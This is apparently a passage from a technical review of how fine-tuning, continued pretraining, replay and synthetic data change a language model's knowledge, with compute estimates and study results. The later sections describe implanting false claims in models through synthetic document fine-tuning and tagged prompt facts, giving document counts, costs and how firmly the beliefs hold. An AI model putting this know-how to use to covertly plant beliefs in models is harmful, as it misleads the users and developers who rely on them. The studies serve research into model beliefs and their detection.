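Watts and colleagues tried to reduce sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimisation, which calculates each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so steers training towards flatter regions. They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on code until they reached the same loss on it. The loss on pretraining text rose by about 0.5 for models pretrained with the standard optimiser and 0.1 for those pretrained with the sharpness-aware one. The advantage grew with the length of pretraining. It remained when the base models had equal losses, so it was not just a result of slower pretraining.

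Curvature measurements support the explanation. Sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning increased with more pretraining, but more slowly under the sharpness-aware method. The simple formula usually overestimated forgetting, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

The method roughly doubles the compute needed for each step, but using it only for a short period at the end of pretraining can be enough. Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, using either the standard recipe or the sharpness-aware method. The sharpness-aware version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 35% less after instruction tuning, but the method did not reduce forgetting after training on music-related text. Higher peak learning rates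 and shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting in the small models, even when they made the base model worse.

Weight decay has a similar effect on results after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Values above the usual 0.1 gave better results. For OLMo-2-1B at 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best value for those tasks was 1.0. Even 140 tokens per parameter is far below the level at which OLMo-1B declined, so these experiments do not show whether weight decay prevents catastrophic overtraining.

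### Fine-tuning a heavily trained model

Meta pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, which is more than 90 times the compute-optimal ratio. Such long pretraining is little reason by itself to collect more fine-tuning data. The larger risk is that ordinary fine-tuning will damage abilities that the new data does not exercise, so it makes sense to test those abilities before and after.

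A learning rate that worked on a less heavily trained model may be too high for one trained longer. Rofin and colleagues compared learning rates in four models with about a billion parameters and found that, at the same training loss on the new data, lower rates preserved more of the models' general ability. They recommend the smallest rate that still gives good results on the new task, though a smaller rate may take more training steps. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that for some tasks no rate will preserve all of a model's general ability.

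When developers publish several checkpoints, the one with the best benchmark scores may not be the best to fine-tune. A checkpoint from before the final learning-rate decay is worth trying, even if it scores slightly lower. These recommendations are based on supervised fine-tuning of models with at most 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether much larger models become fragile at the same number of tokens per parameter, or whether reinforcement learning does as much damage as supervised fine-tuning.

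## What does continued pretraining cost in tokens and compute?

Developers use continued pretraining when they have far more new text than is usual for fine-tuning, such as a large collection in another language or several years of new web pages. In the standard method, the developer takes a finished model, raises the learning rate again, trains on the new text with some of the old text mixed in, and then lowers the rate.

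*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Gupta, Thérien and colleagues, 2023) tested the changes in learning rate. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same team, then added replay (mixing in old text) and compared the result with retraining from scratch.

### Raising and lowering the learning rate

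Pretraining usually ends with the learning rate at about a tenth of its peak, so developers raise it again when they continue training. Gupta and colleagues took a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and trained it without replay on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources. In one run the learning rate stayed constant. In the others it rose to half the original peak, the full peak or twice the peak, and then fell again.

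For the first 100 billion tokens, the model with a constant learning rate had the lowest loss on SlimPajama, but by the end all the models with a raised rate had a lower loss. After 200 billion tokens, its loss was also higher than that of a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. Raising the rate lowered the loss only with a lot of new text, although a schedule that reduced the rate sooner might have done so earlier.

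A higher peak learning rate gave a lower loss on SlimPajama and a higher loss on the Pile. How gradually the rate rose hardly mattered. When the rate started at its peak, the loss spiked briefly and then recovered.

Raising the learning rate increases loss somewhat even when the training text stays the same. Ibrahim and colleagues took a model pretrained on the Pile and continued training it on the Pile. Returning the learning rate to its original peak raised the Pile loss by up to 0.1 nats, compared with up to 0.35 when they trained on SlimPajama instead. With twice the peak, the increases were 0.2 and 0.45. The change of text therefore added about 0.25 nats in both cases, and the higher learning rate caused the rest.

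Models whose learning rate stayed high ended training with a clearly higher loss on the new text than models whose rate came down again at the end.

To avoid this cycle, a developer can keep the learning rate at a moderate constant level and save the model before a short final decay. Users get the decayed version, and the next update starts from the saved one. Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three successive 100-billion-token portions of SlimPajama and found almost no forgetting between them. All three portions came from the same distribution, so the experiment does not show how well the method works when the type of text changes. They also report that DeepSeek trained a DeepSeek-V2 checkpoint saved before decay on another 6 trillion tokens with 30% replay, and that the model got much better at writing code while keeping most of its ability in ordinary language.

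### Replay

Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then trained it on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Any Pile text replayed in this second stage replaced new text, so the total stayed fixed. With 25% replay, for example, the German run had 150 billion tokens of German and 50 billion from the Pile.

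| Training after the Pile | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new text |
|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| SlimPajama, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 |
| SlimPajama, 50% replay | 2.16 | 2.54 |
| *Pile and SlimPajama together, from scratch* | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| German, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| German, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| German, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| German, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 |
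| *Pile and German together, from scratch* | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the update, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. A model trained only on German had a Pile loss of 3.97, so pretraining on the Pile had lowered the loss by 1.80 nats. Training on German without replay then raised it by 1.39 nats, undoing 77% of that improvement. The same calculation for SlimPajama gives 79%. A model that integrated new data with what it already knew would have lost less, even though these new datasets were unusually large compared with the old one.

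Pretraining on English did not hinder the model from learning German. The pretrained model reached a loss of 1.11 on German, compared with 1.17 for a model trained from scratch on the same German text.

Replaying a little of the old text prevented much of the forgetting. Mixing 2 billion tokens from the Pile into 198 billion of German cut the rise in Pile loss by about half and made the German loss only 0.01 higher than without replay. German differs more from the Pile than SlimPajama does and needed more replay, so the team chose 5% for SlimPajama and 25% for German. With these shares, average loss over the old and new text came within 0.02 of that from retraining on everything.

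For someone who already has the old model, the SlimPajama update took half the compute of retraining, and the German update took 40%. The results were similar for a model with about 10 billion parameters, tested only on SlimPajama. With 5% replay, it averaged 47.7% on a set of benchmarks, against 48.0% for the retrained model. But on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, it scored 28.8%, against 37.8% for the retrained model. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training data explains the MMLU gap. They ran each experiment only once, so chance may also have contributed.

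### Predicting the change in loss

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found a formula for the loss at any point during continued pretraining:

L = L₀ + A · (S_old + S_new)^−α − C₁ · F_old − C₂ · F_new + B · [1 − (1 + E · S_new)^−β]

S_old is the sum of the learning rates over every step of pretraining, and S_new is the same sum for continued pretraining. Both measure the amount of training, giving more weight to larger steps. F_old and F_new measure the effect of lowering the learning rate in each stage. Each reduction lowers the loss gradually, over roughly the next thousand steps. The remaining letters are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for the loss on old text and on new text.

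The earlier terms describe how the loss would have developed if the text had stayed the same. The last term is the effect of the change in text. It raises the loss on old text, for which B is positive, and lowers the loss on new text.

The effect comes quickly at first and then slows down. If β were 0.5, for instance, half of the eventual shift would have happened when E · S_new reached 3, but 90% would not have happened until it reached 99, which takes 33 times as much training at a constant learning rate.

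The last term does not include S_old. Wang and colleagues switched models to new text after different amounts of pretraining, and the resulting shifts were nearly the same. Under the counting argument, the models that switched later should have shifted more slowly. The shift was also the same for models of different sizes, although the largest had only 1.7 billion parameters. In Liew and Kato's formula, however, longer pretraining slows later gains, so the shift may be independent of the amount of pretraining only within a limited range.

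The formula also explains when a model can recover its old abilities without replay. As training continues, the loss on old text moves towards the level that a model trained only on the new text would reach. If pretraining was short or the two kinds of text are similar, that level may be below the starting loss, in which case the loss rises and then falls below where it started. If a well-trained model starts below that level, no amount of new text will bring its loss back to the starting value. Replay helps because it brings the training mix closer to the old text. Wang and colleagues found that the shift changes exponentially with the share of replay.

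They also found that a model whose learning rate had not fully decayed reached a lower loss on the new text, which agrees with the fine-tuning results of Yano and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues got worse results on both datasets when they started from earlier Pythia checkpoints, but those checkpoints had also been trained on less text.

A developer still has to choose a peak learning rate. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (*Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, 2026) predict the best rate from experiments on models with 100 and 500 million parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter model that had already seen 6 trillion tokens, they predicted a peak of 0.00005 for an update of 55 billion tokens. The model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks at that rate and 51.0 at 0.00003. At 0.0005, ten times the predicted rate, the average fell to 47.6, with an especially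 large drop on mathematics problems.

### Keeping a model up to date

The web changes gradually, so bringing a model up to date is a smaller change than teaching it German. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied this using 114 web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 110 billion tokens from the first crawl, then updated them on each later crawl in turn. In the longer runs, each update used about 2.9 billion tokens, for a total of 440 billion including the initial training.

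For comparison, they trained a reference model from scratch on 220 billion tokens drawn equally from all the crawls. They also trained seven models, on 1.16 trillion tokens in total, to imitate a developer who retrains from scratch about every two years. The table gives each method's average loss minus the reference model's, in nats. "Current" is the crawl a model was last trained on, and "older" and "later" are the crawls before and after it.

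| Method | Older | Current | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | +0.082 | −0.011 | +0.145 |
| Half replay | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.151 |
| Half replay, with a peak rate that falls over the years | −0.002 | +0.016 | +0.154 |
| Equal shares from every crawl so far | +0.001 | +0.044 | +0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | +0.037 | +0.163 |

About 2.9 billion tokens a month, or 35 billion a year, were enough to make a model slightly better than the reference model on the current web crawl. With about 1 billion tokens a month, the model was 0.027 nats worse than the reference. The updated models had also received every earlier update, so we can't tell from these results how much text it would take to bring a 2013 model up to date in a single step.

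Without replay, the models were on average 0.082 nats worse than the reference on older crawls. Using old text for half of each update removed nearly all of this gap but made the models 0.018 nats worse on the current crawl. Drawing equally from every crawl resembles the pooling in the counting argument. With this method, less than 1% of the text in the last update came from the current crawl, and the model learned that crawl less well.

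Another way to limit forgetting is to penalise the KL divergence from the previous month's model. In these experiments it made almost no difference.

The best share of replay depended on the subject. Making replay half of the training data raised the loss on documentation for current versions of PyTorch, a software library released in 2016, by 0.034 nats. It lowered the loss on documentation for NumPy, a library from 1995, by 0.032 nats. Old web pages contain plenty about NumPy, but many were written before PyTorch existed.

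Some of the forgetting may also matter little in practice. Li and colleagues tested how well models predict proper nouns in Wikipedia articles, a rough measure of factual knowledge, and found that models trained without replay stayed competitive even on older articles. They suggest that part of the forgetting on web pages reflects things like changes in formatting.

Retraining every two years took 2.6 times as much compute as updating, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who needs a current model throughout the decade. A developer who wanted only the final model could have trained the reference model from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the long series of updates used. When the updates were limited to 220 billion tokens in total, the final updated models did not quite match the reference model.

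The best peak learning rate for these monthly updates was about a thirtieth of the original peak, and higher rates made every measure worse. Ibrahim and colleagues returned to the full original peak, but their updates used 200 to 300 billion tokens. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the monthly updates being smaller and more frequent. A developer with a few billion new tokens should therefore raise the rate much less than one with hundreds of billions.

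### Calculating the compute

The rule that Barnett used to estimate training compute can be written as

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

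For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (10^11) = 4.2 × 10^21 operations

An H100, a common AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations per second at the precision used for training. Training runs reach only part of that speed. At 40% of it, the update takes about 2,900 H100-hours, or just under two days on 64 chips. The next table applies the same assumptions to other amounts of text for a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens.

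| Training tokens | Operations | Share of pretraining | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.007% | 29 |
| 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 | 0.07% | 290 |
| 100 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 | 0.67% | 2,900 |
| 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 6.7% | 29,000 |
| 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 100% | 440,000 |

Replay lengthens the run if the developer keeps all the new text. If replay makes up 25% of the tokens, 100 billion new tokens become a run of 133 billion, which takes about 3,900 H100-hours. Trial runs to find a good learning rate can take more compute than the replay. Zhou and colleagues report that predicting the settings from small models cut the compute for this search by 70–90%.

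The rule is approximate. Zhou and colleagues report using 2.1 × 10^21 operations to update an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 billion tokens, while the rule gives 2.6 × 10^21.

They also estimate how much a model's earlier training is worth, in compute, on the new text. They fit a curve to the loss that small models reach on that text with a given amount of compute, then find the compute at which the curve matches the pretrained model's loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this was 7 × 10^20 operations. Its pretraining took about 2.9 × 10^23 operations by the 6ND rule, roughly 400 times as many, and the update alone took three times the estimated 7 × 10^20.

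It is hard to believe that this is literally true, since it would mean that nearly all the pretraining was useless for the new text, 82% of which was general English. The curve comes from models at most a sixteenth of the size, and a small error in loss again means a large error in compute. The method predicted a good learning rate, but its estimate of the value of pretraining is much less certain.

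Most of the evidence for the recipe also comes from updates that were large compared with pretraining. Ibrahim and colleagues' new datasets were at least two thirds the size of the old one, whereas a 100-billion-token update is less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. Zhou and colleagues' update was much closer to that, at about 0.9% of their model's pretraining, but they did not compare it with retraining from scratch.

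### Including the data from the start

Continued pretraining takes little compute because it starts from a model that has already been trained. A developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway could instead include the special data in the general corpus. This takes no extra compute if the special data replaces general text.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), Baek, Maini and colleagues at the company DatologyAI tested this with three datasets of about 300 million tokens each, covering symbolic music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. For some models all the text was general, while for others up to 5% came from one of the special datasets, repeated as needed. They then fine-tuned each model on the special dataset and stopped when the model's loss on held-out text began to rise.

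| Special data | Fall in final loss | Pretraining tokens saved | Gap to a 3B model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The third column compares how much pretraining the two methods needed to reach the same loss after fine-tuning. These amounts can differ a lot even when the final losses are close. The last column compares the specialised 1-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter model that had only general pretraining before fine-tuning. The smaller model did better only on proofs.

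The benefit of early exposure seems to grow as the special data becomes less like the general text. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, early exposure to translated sentences lowered the final loss by about 2% when a tenth of the other pretraining text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only a thousandth was. But standard measures of similarity gave conflicting results on which of music, proofs and chemistry was closest to web text, so the benefit for a new subject is hard to predict.

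Baek and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to less overfitting, in which a model learns the details of its training examples and does worse on new ones. In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out text began to rise after about five passes through the special data. During pretraining, when most of each batch was general text, the model could go through the special data more than 30 times. Models that had trained on the special data during pretraining also needed less fine-tuning, so they forgot less of their general knowledge.

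Mixing 10% general text into the fine-tuning data (replay) helped the ordinary models learn music, but they still did much worse than models that had seen music in pretraining, even when those models were fine-tuned without replay.

Baek and colleagues advise developers to include specialized data as early as possible, but their results support this only for fairly large datasets. With 3 or 30 million tokens of music, early inclusion helped less as pretraining got longer, and sometimes hurt performance. For the 30-million-token set, they got better results by starting with a model pretrained on 180 billion tokens of general data and making music 1% of the last 20 billion tokens.

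That late mixture repeated the music about seven times. The team also tried adding the music at 0.1% throughout pretraining, which would repeat it equally often, so the number of repetitions can't fully explain why late inclusion worked better. Later batches tend to have more influence on the finished model, which is one possible reason. The main experiments spread the special data over all of pretraining, so they do not separate the effect of seeing it early from that of seeing it throughout.

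A developer who has no pretraining run planned must weigh the cost of a new one against the savings from using a smaller model. Baek and colleagues estimate that pretraining a specialised 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one once the model has processed about a trillion tokens in use, or a billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Counting only arithmetic operations lowers the break-even point to about 300 billion tokens, because pretraining takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations and the smaller model saves about 4 billion per token. For music and chemistry, the smaller model would also be less accurate than the larger one.

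## How much text does it take to teach a model a fact it will rely on?

A model's loss on medical papers can fall a long way without the model learning much medicine. Medical papers share a subject and a writing style, and adapting to these is enough to improve the model's predictions. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how much of the change in loss comes from topic, from style and from facts.

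### Topic and style change first

They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing one property at a time. For example, it rewrote an abstract about a rare tumour in three ways: as a passage about financial fraud with the same structure, as a chatty account of the same tumour, and as an equally academic abstract with the medical facts changed.

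The losses on two versions show which one the model favours:

log [p(original) ÷ p(rewrite)] = loss on rewrite − loss on original

If this difference grows for the chatty rewrites during fine-tuning, the model has shifted towards academic style.

Topic and style accounted for most of the fall in loss on PubMed and most of the rise in loss on general web text. Training on 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts was enough to produce a strong preference for biomedical topics and academic style in the first ten tokens of a text. The models' preference for true abstracts over altered ones grew steadily but much more slowly.

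The models also needed very few trainable parameters to learn these preferences. Zhang and Wu compared full fine-tuning with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA with only 0.02% of the parameters trainable shifted topic and style about as far as full fine-tuning did, but it considerably limited how well the models learned facts from large datasets. A higher learning rate strengthened the preferences for topic and style but taught the models no more facts.

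The share for facts is small partly because of how it was measured. A fact affects only a few tokens in an abstract, while style affects nearly all of them, so even valuable facts contribute little to the average loss. The capacity result doesn't have this problem, because it compares how facts are learned under two training methods. The work also depends on ChatGPT changing only what it was told to, which human checks found it did about 95% of the time.

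### What a few exposures can do

A single text can affect a model after very few exposures, though not always in the intended way. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this with *Outlandish*, a set of 1,320 generated texts. Each of 12 keywords (colours, places, jobs or foods) appears in 110 texts, which range from plain truths to shuffled words. One text describes hurricanes as popular gathering places that collect cold air in their centres, and ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion.

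The researchers tested each text in a separate training run. During ordinary fine-tuning or continued pretraining, they replaced one of the eight examples in each batch with the text for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then gave the model prompts that shared the text's theme but were otherwise unrelated to it, such as "The color of the sand typically is". After training on the hurricane text, the model suggested vermilion as the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

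Sun and colleagues call this *priming*, and measure it as

priming = average of [p(keyword) after training ÷ p(keyword) before training]

over the unrelated prompts. The best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in the Outlandish text before training. When that probability was below about one in a thousand, the text usually caused priming, and above that level there was very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so it isn't simply an effect of dividing by a small number.

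When the text appeared once every 20 batches, the pattern was already clear after three appearances in roughly 480 training examples. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, and also when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

The least expected keywords spread furthest, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model absorbs unexpected data without much effect. The larger token force on surprising words can't be the whole explanation, because that force is already close to its maximum when a word has a probability of one in a hundred. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism. Priming rose together with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma.

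One experiment tested whether surprise causes priming, the spread of a text's keyword to other contexts, by rewriting 48 of the texts with the worst priming so that they led up to the keyword through intermediate ideas. The rewriting made the keyword less surprising and reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. In PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of the parameter updates reduced priming by 96% and left memorisation largely intact.

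Priming changes how often a word comes up, which is different from learning a fact. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested factual recall. They collected questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never answered correctly, and trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the questions and their answers. After ten passes through this data, the model answered every question correctly in most runs with 500 or fewer questions, and answered 98% correctly with 3,000.

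Ten exposures are thus enough for a model to learn an answer, at least when the test repeats the training question. But as the number of new facts grew, the model's accuracy fell on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When some answers were overrepresented in the training data, the model also tended to give those answers to other questions.

### When thousands of exposures leave almost no trace

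A model can also fail to learn facts at all when they make up too small a share of its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with biographies of invented people, following Allen-Zhu and Li's design, and varied the share of biographies. They reworded each biography every time it appeared, and tested whether the model could complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

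Models with 70 million parameters were trained from scratch on 32 billion tokens, using 320,000 biographies. Their accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 25% of the mix or less, and rose steadily once the share passed 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, learned almost nothing when the share was 30% or less but reached 80% accuracy at 40%.

Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even when the team trained the smaller model for 16 times as long and the larger one for four times as long. By the paper's own token counts, the smaller model had then seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. (The paper's text gives these two figures the other way round.)

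At around 2 bits per parameter, the smaller model could have stored the attributes of all 320,000 people several times over, so the models did not simply run out of room. Gu and colleagues argue that the biographies compete with web text for limited capacity, and that a well-trained model uses it wherever it lowers the overall loss most.

Suppose a fact appears once every 10 million tokens. Storing one bit of information about it reduces the model's loss by one bit each time it appears, or 10^−7 bits per token on average. If the same capacity could reduce the loss by 2 × 10^−7 bits per token on common patterns in web text, the best model doesn't store the fact. If the fact becomes three times as common, storing it reduces the loss by 3 × 10^−7 bits per token, so the best model stores it. The biographies are all equally common, so they become worth storing at about the same point, which explains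 the sudden jump.

Larger models have already captured more of the common patterns, so each further bit they spend on web text saves less. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^−α, the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth learning is

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Gu and colleagues measured α as 0.283, which gives a predicted exponent of 1.283. In experiments with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, they measured an exponent of 1.152, so a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They found a similar trend within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in training text.

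The theory also predicts that removing some of the biographies can help, because each remaining one then appears more often. With 410-million-parameter models, keeping 25%, 50% or 56.25% of the biographies raised accuracy over the whole set from near zero to 24%, 37% and 40%, respectively. When 62.5% were kept, accuracy was still near zero.

The strategy also worked in continued pretraining, when the team trained a Pythia model further on the Pile mixed with 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, which made up 10% of the tokens. Dropping half of the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. Adding very short versions of the facts, without changing the biographies' overall share of the tokens, increased that number by up to 20 times.

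Allen-Zhu and Li found that 1,000 exposures almost made up for a training mix full of junk. The results likely differ because their junk contained little worth storing, while web text always contains more patterns to learn.

This is the clearest case of new data having almost no effect, but it does not work as the counting argument describes. The weight of the new data stays close to zero up to a threshold instead of growing smoothly, and the formula does not include the amount of text the model read in the past. The new facts compete with the other text in the current mix, so a developer can avoid the problem by making each fact more frequent. Real datasets should show a less abrupt change because a mixture of common and rare facts would cross the threshold gradually.

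### Turning a few books into usable knowledge

In a small collection of documents, each fact may appear only once. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies suggest that repeating the documents will not be enough, because their models could answer questions about people only after training on biographies with varied wording.

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) used this idea to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, things and ideas in a document and then write about how pairs or triples of them are related. For an article about dentistry, one generated text might discuss fluoride and tooth enamel. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for each original token.

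The researchers trained the model on the generated text for two passes, with some general text as replay, and then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without giving it the books. This training improved accuracy 80% as much as having the books available while answering. Training directly on the books, or on repeated paraphrases of them, worked much less well.

Each doubling of the number of generated tokens raised accuracy by about the same number of points. The last doubling took more than 200 million tokens, compared with a few million near the start.

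GPT-4 may have added some of its own knowledge to the text, since it could answer 51% of the questions without the books and 86% with them. But the variety of the text probably accounts for much of the gain, because each prompt for generating the text included the source document, and paraphrasing the same documents helped much less.

The 455 million tokens are about 0.003% of the 15 trillion in Llama 3's pretraining data. By the 6ND rule, training on them twice takes about 4.4 × 10^19 operations, or around 30 H100-hours at the speed assumed for continued pretraining. This estimate doesn't include the replay text or generating the documents.

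### Implanting a false claim

The books added knowledge that the model mostly lacked, but replacing something it already knows is a harder test. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes many documents that all treat a chosen claim as true, and a developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. Another model then turned the description into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a LoRA adapter on the combined text.

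They chose claims that varied in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, and others were false versions of recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour. Others contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, and some were "egregious", such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

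Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like something it learned in pretraining. They tested the depth of a belief in three ways. First, they checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks. A model that has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they checked whether the belief survived a challenge. They told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model's activations represented the claim as true.

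The trained models used most of the claims in related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. A persuasive system prompt worked about as well in related tasks, but the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that directly edits the parameters linking a subject to an object, did poorly on nearly everything. Giving a trained reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, more tokens to think with made little difference, up to the 1,200 the researchers tested.

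The models generally began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, they answered direct questions about the more plausible claims consistently, while more text continued to increase their belief in egregious ones. Repeating far fewer distinct documents for the same number of training steps also worked for plausible claims. But for one egregious claim, cutting the number of distinct documents in this way from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%.

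Varied documents mattered most for teaching the model to use the claim. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that required applying the claim. Citing credible people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference. Stating the claim clearly and avoiding contradictions between documents helped more.

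Generating the documents for each claim cost about $80 with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. By the 6ND rule, training on the 20 million tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^18 operations, or six H100-hours.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

Training instilled the egregious claims less firmly. The model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

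A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. In a stricter test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and looked for any single direction in the activations that separated false from true. They tested each probe on a subject they had left out of its training. The probes identified as false most of the implausible claims, but none about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about earlier events.

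Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to the false answer before training predicted how well it would adopt the claim, explaining close to 60% of the variation on most tests. They do not identify the mechanism. A likely explanation is that many other facts the model knows, such as those about orbits, tides and satellites, depend on the law of gravity, while few depend on the oven temperature for a cake. Training on documents that state a false law of gravity changes the law and some of its consequences but leaves much of the rest in place, so asking the model to look for errors can bring up knowledge that contradicts the claim.

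An unusual internal representation does not prove that a model treats a claim as false. The researchers found that the stricter probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. Their generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than web text does, so the probe may have partly detected the writing style.

The model was trained on about 20 million tokens supporting each of the 24 claims, compared with some 15 trillion tokens in pretraining, a ratio of roughly one to 750,000. Most claims took hold firmly and a few did not, although a simple token count would predict the same weak effect for all of them. The resistance evidently depends on the content of the pretraining data. The amount of relevant text could still matter, since pretraining data surely contains far more about gravity than about Dustin Johnson's career. The researchers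 did not count such passages, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the number of contradicting documents and the number of beliefs that depend on the claim.

Without precautions, the method also made models bring up the implanted subject when answering loosely related questions, much as training on the Outlandish texts spread their keywords to other contexts. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this. So did putting a special marker before each document without training the model to predict the marker, apparently because the model learned to bring up the claim unprompted mainly after the marker.

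### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to replace these runs with a single one. They put a false fact in a special tag in the system prompt, followed it with a document that assumed the fact was true, and trained Qwen3-8B on such pairs for many facts. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model about it.

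A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model had never trained on, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each fact had 100 documents, so the largest run used about a million.

More documents about the same facts helped much less. In a separate experiment with 40 training facts, the belief rate on new facts was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. The two experiments differed in some details, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the model needed many different facts to learn a general way of treating tagged statements. Once it has learned this, a new fact takes only one sentence in the prompt.

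The model believed each fact less deeply than a model trained on that fact alone. It often came close to the single-fact model on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough estimates. But it changed its answer more often when a user disputed it, and it was more likely to name the prompt as its source when a fact concerned events after its training data ended.

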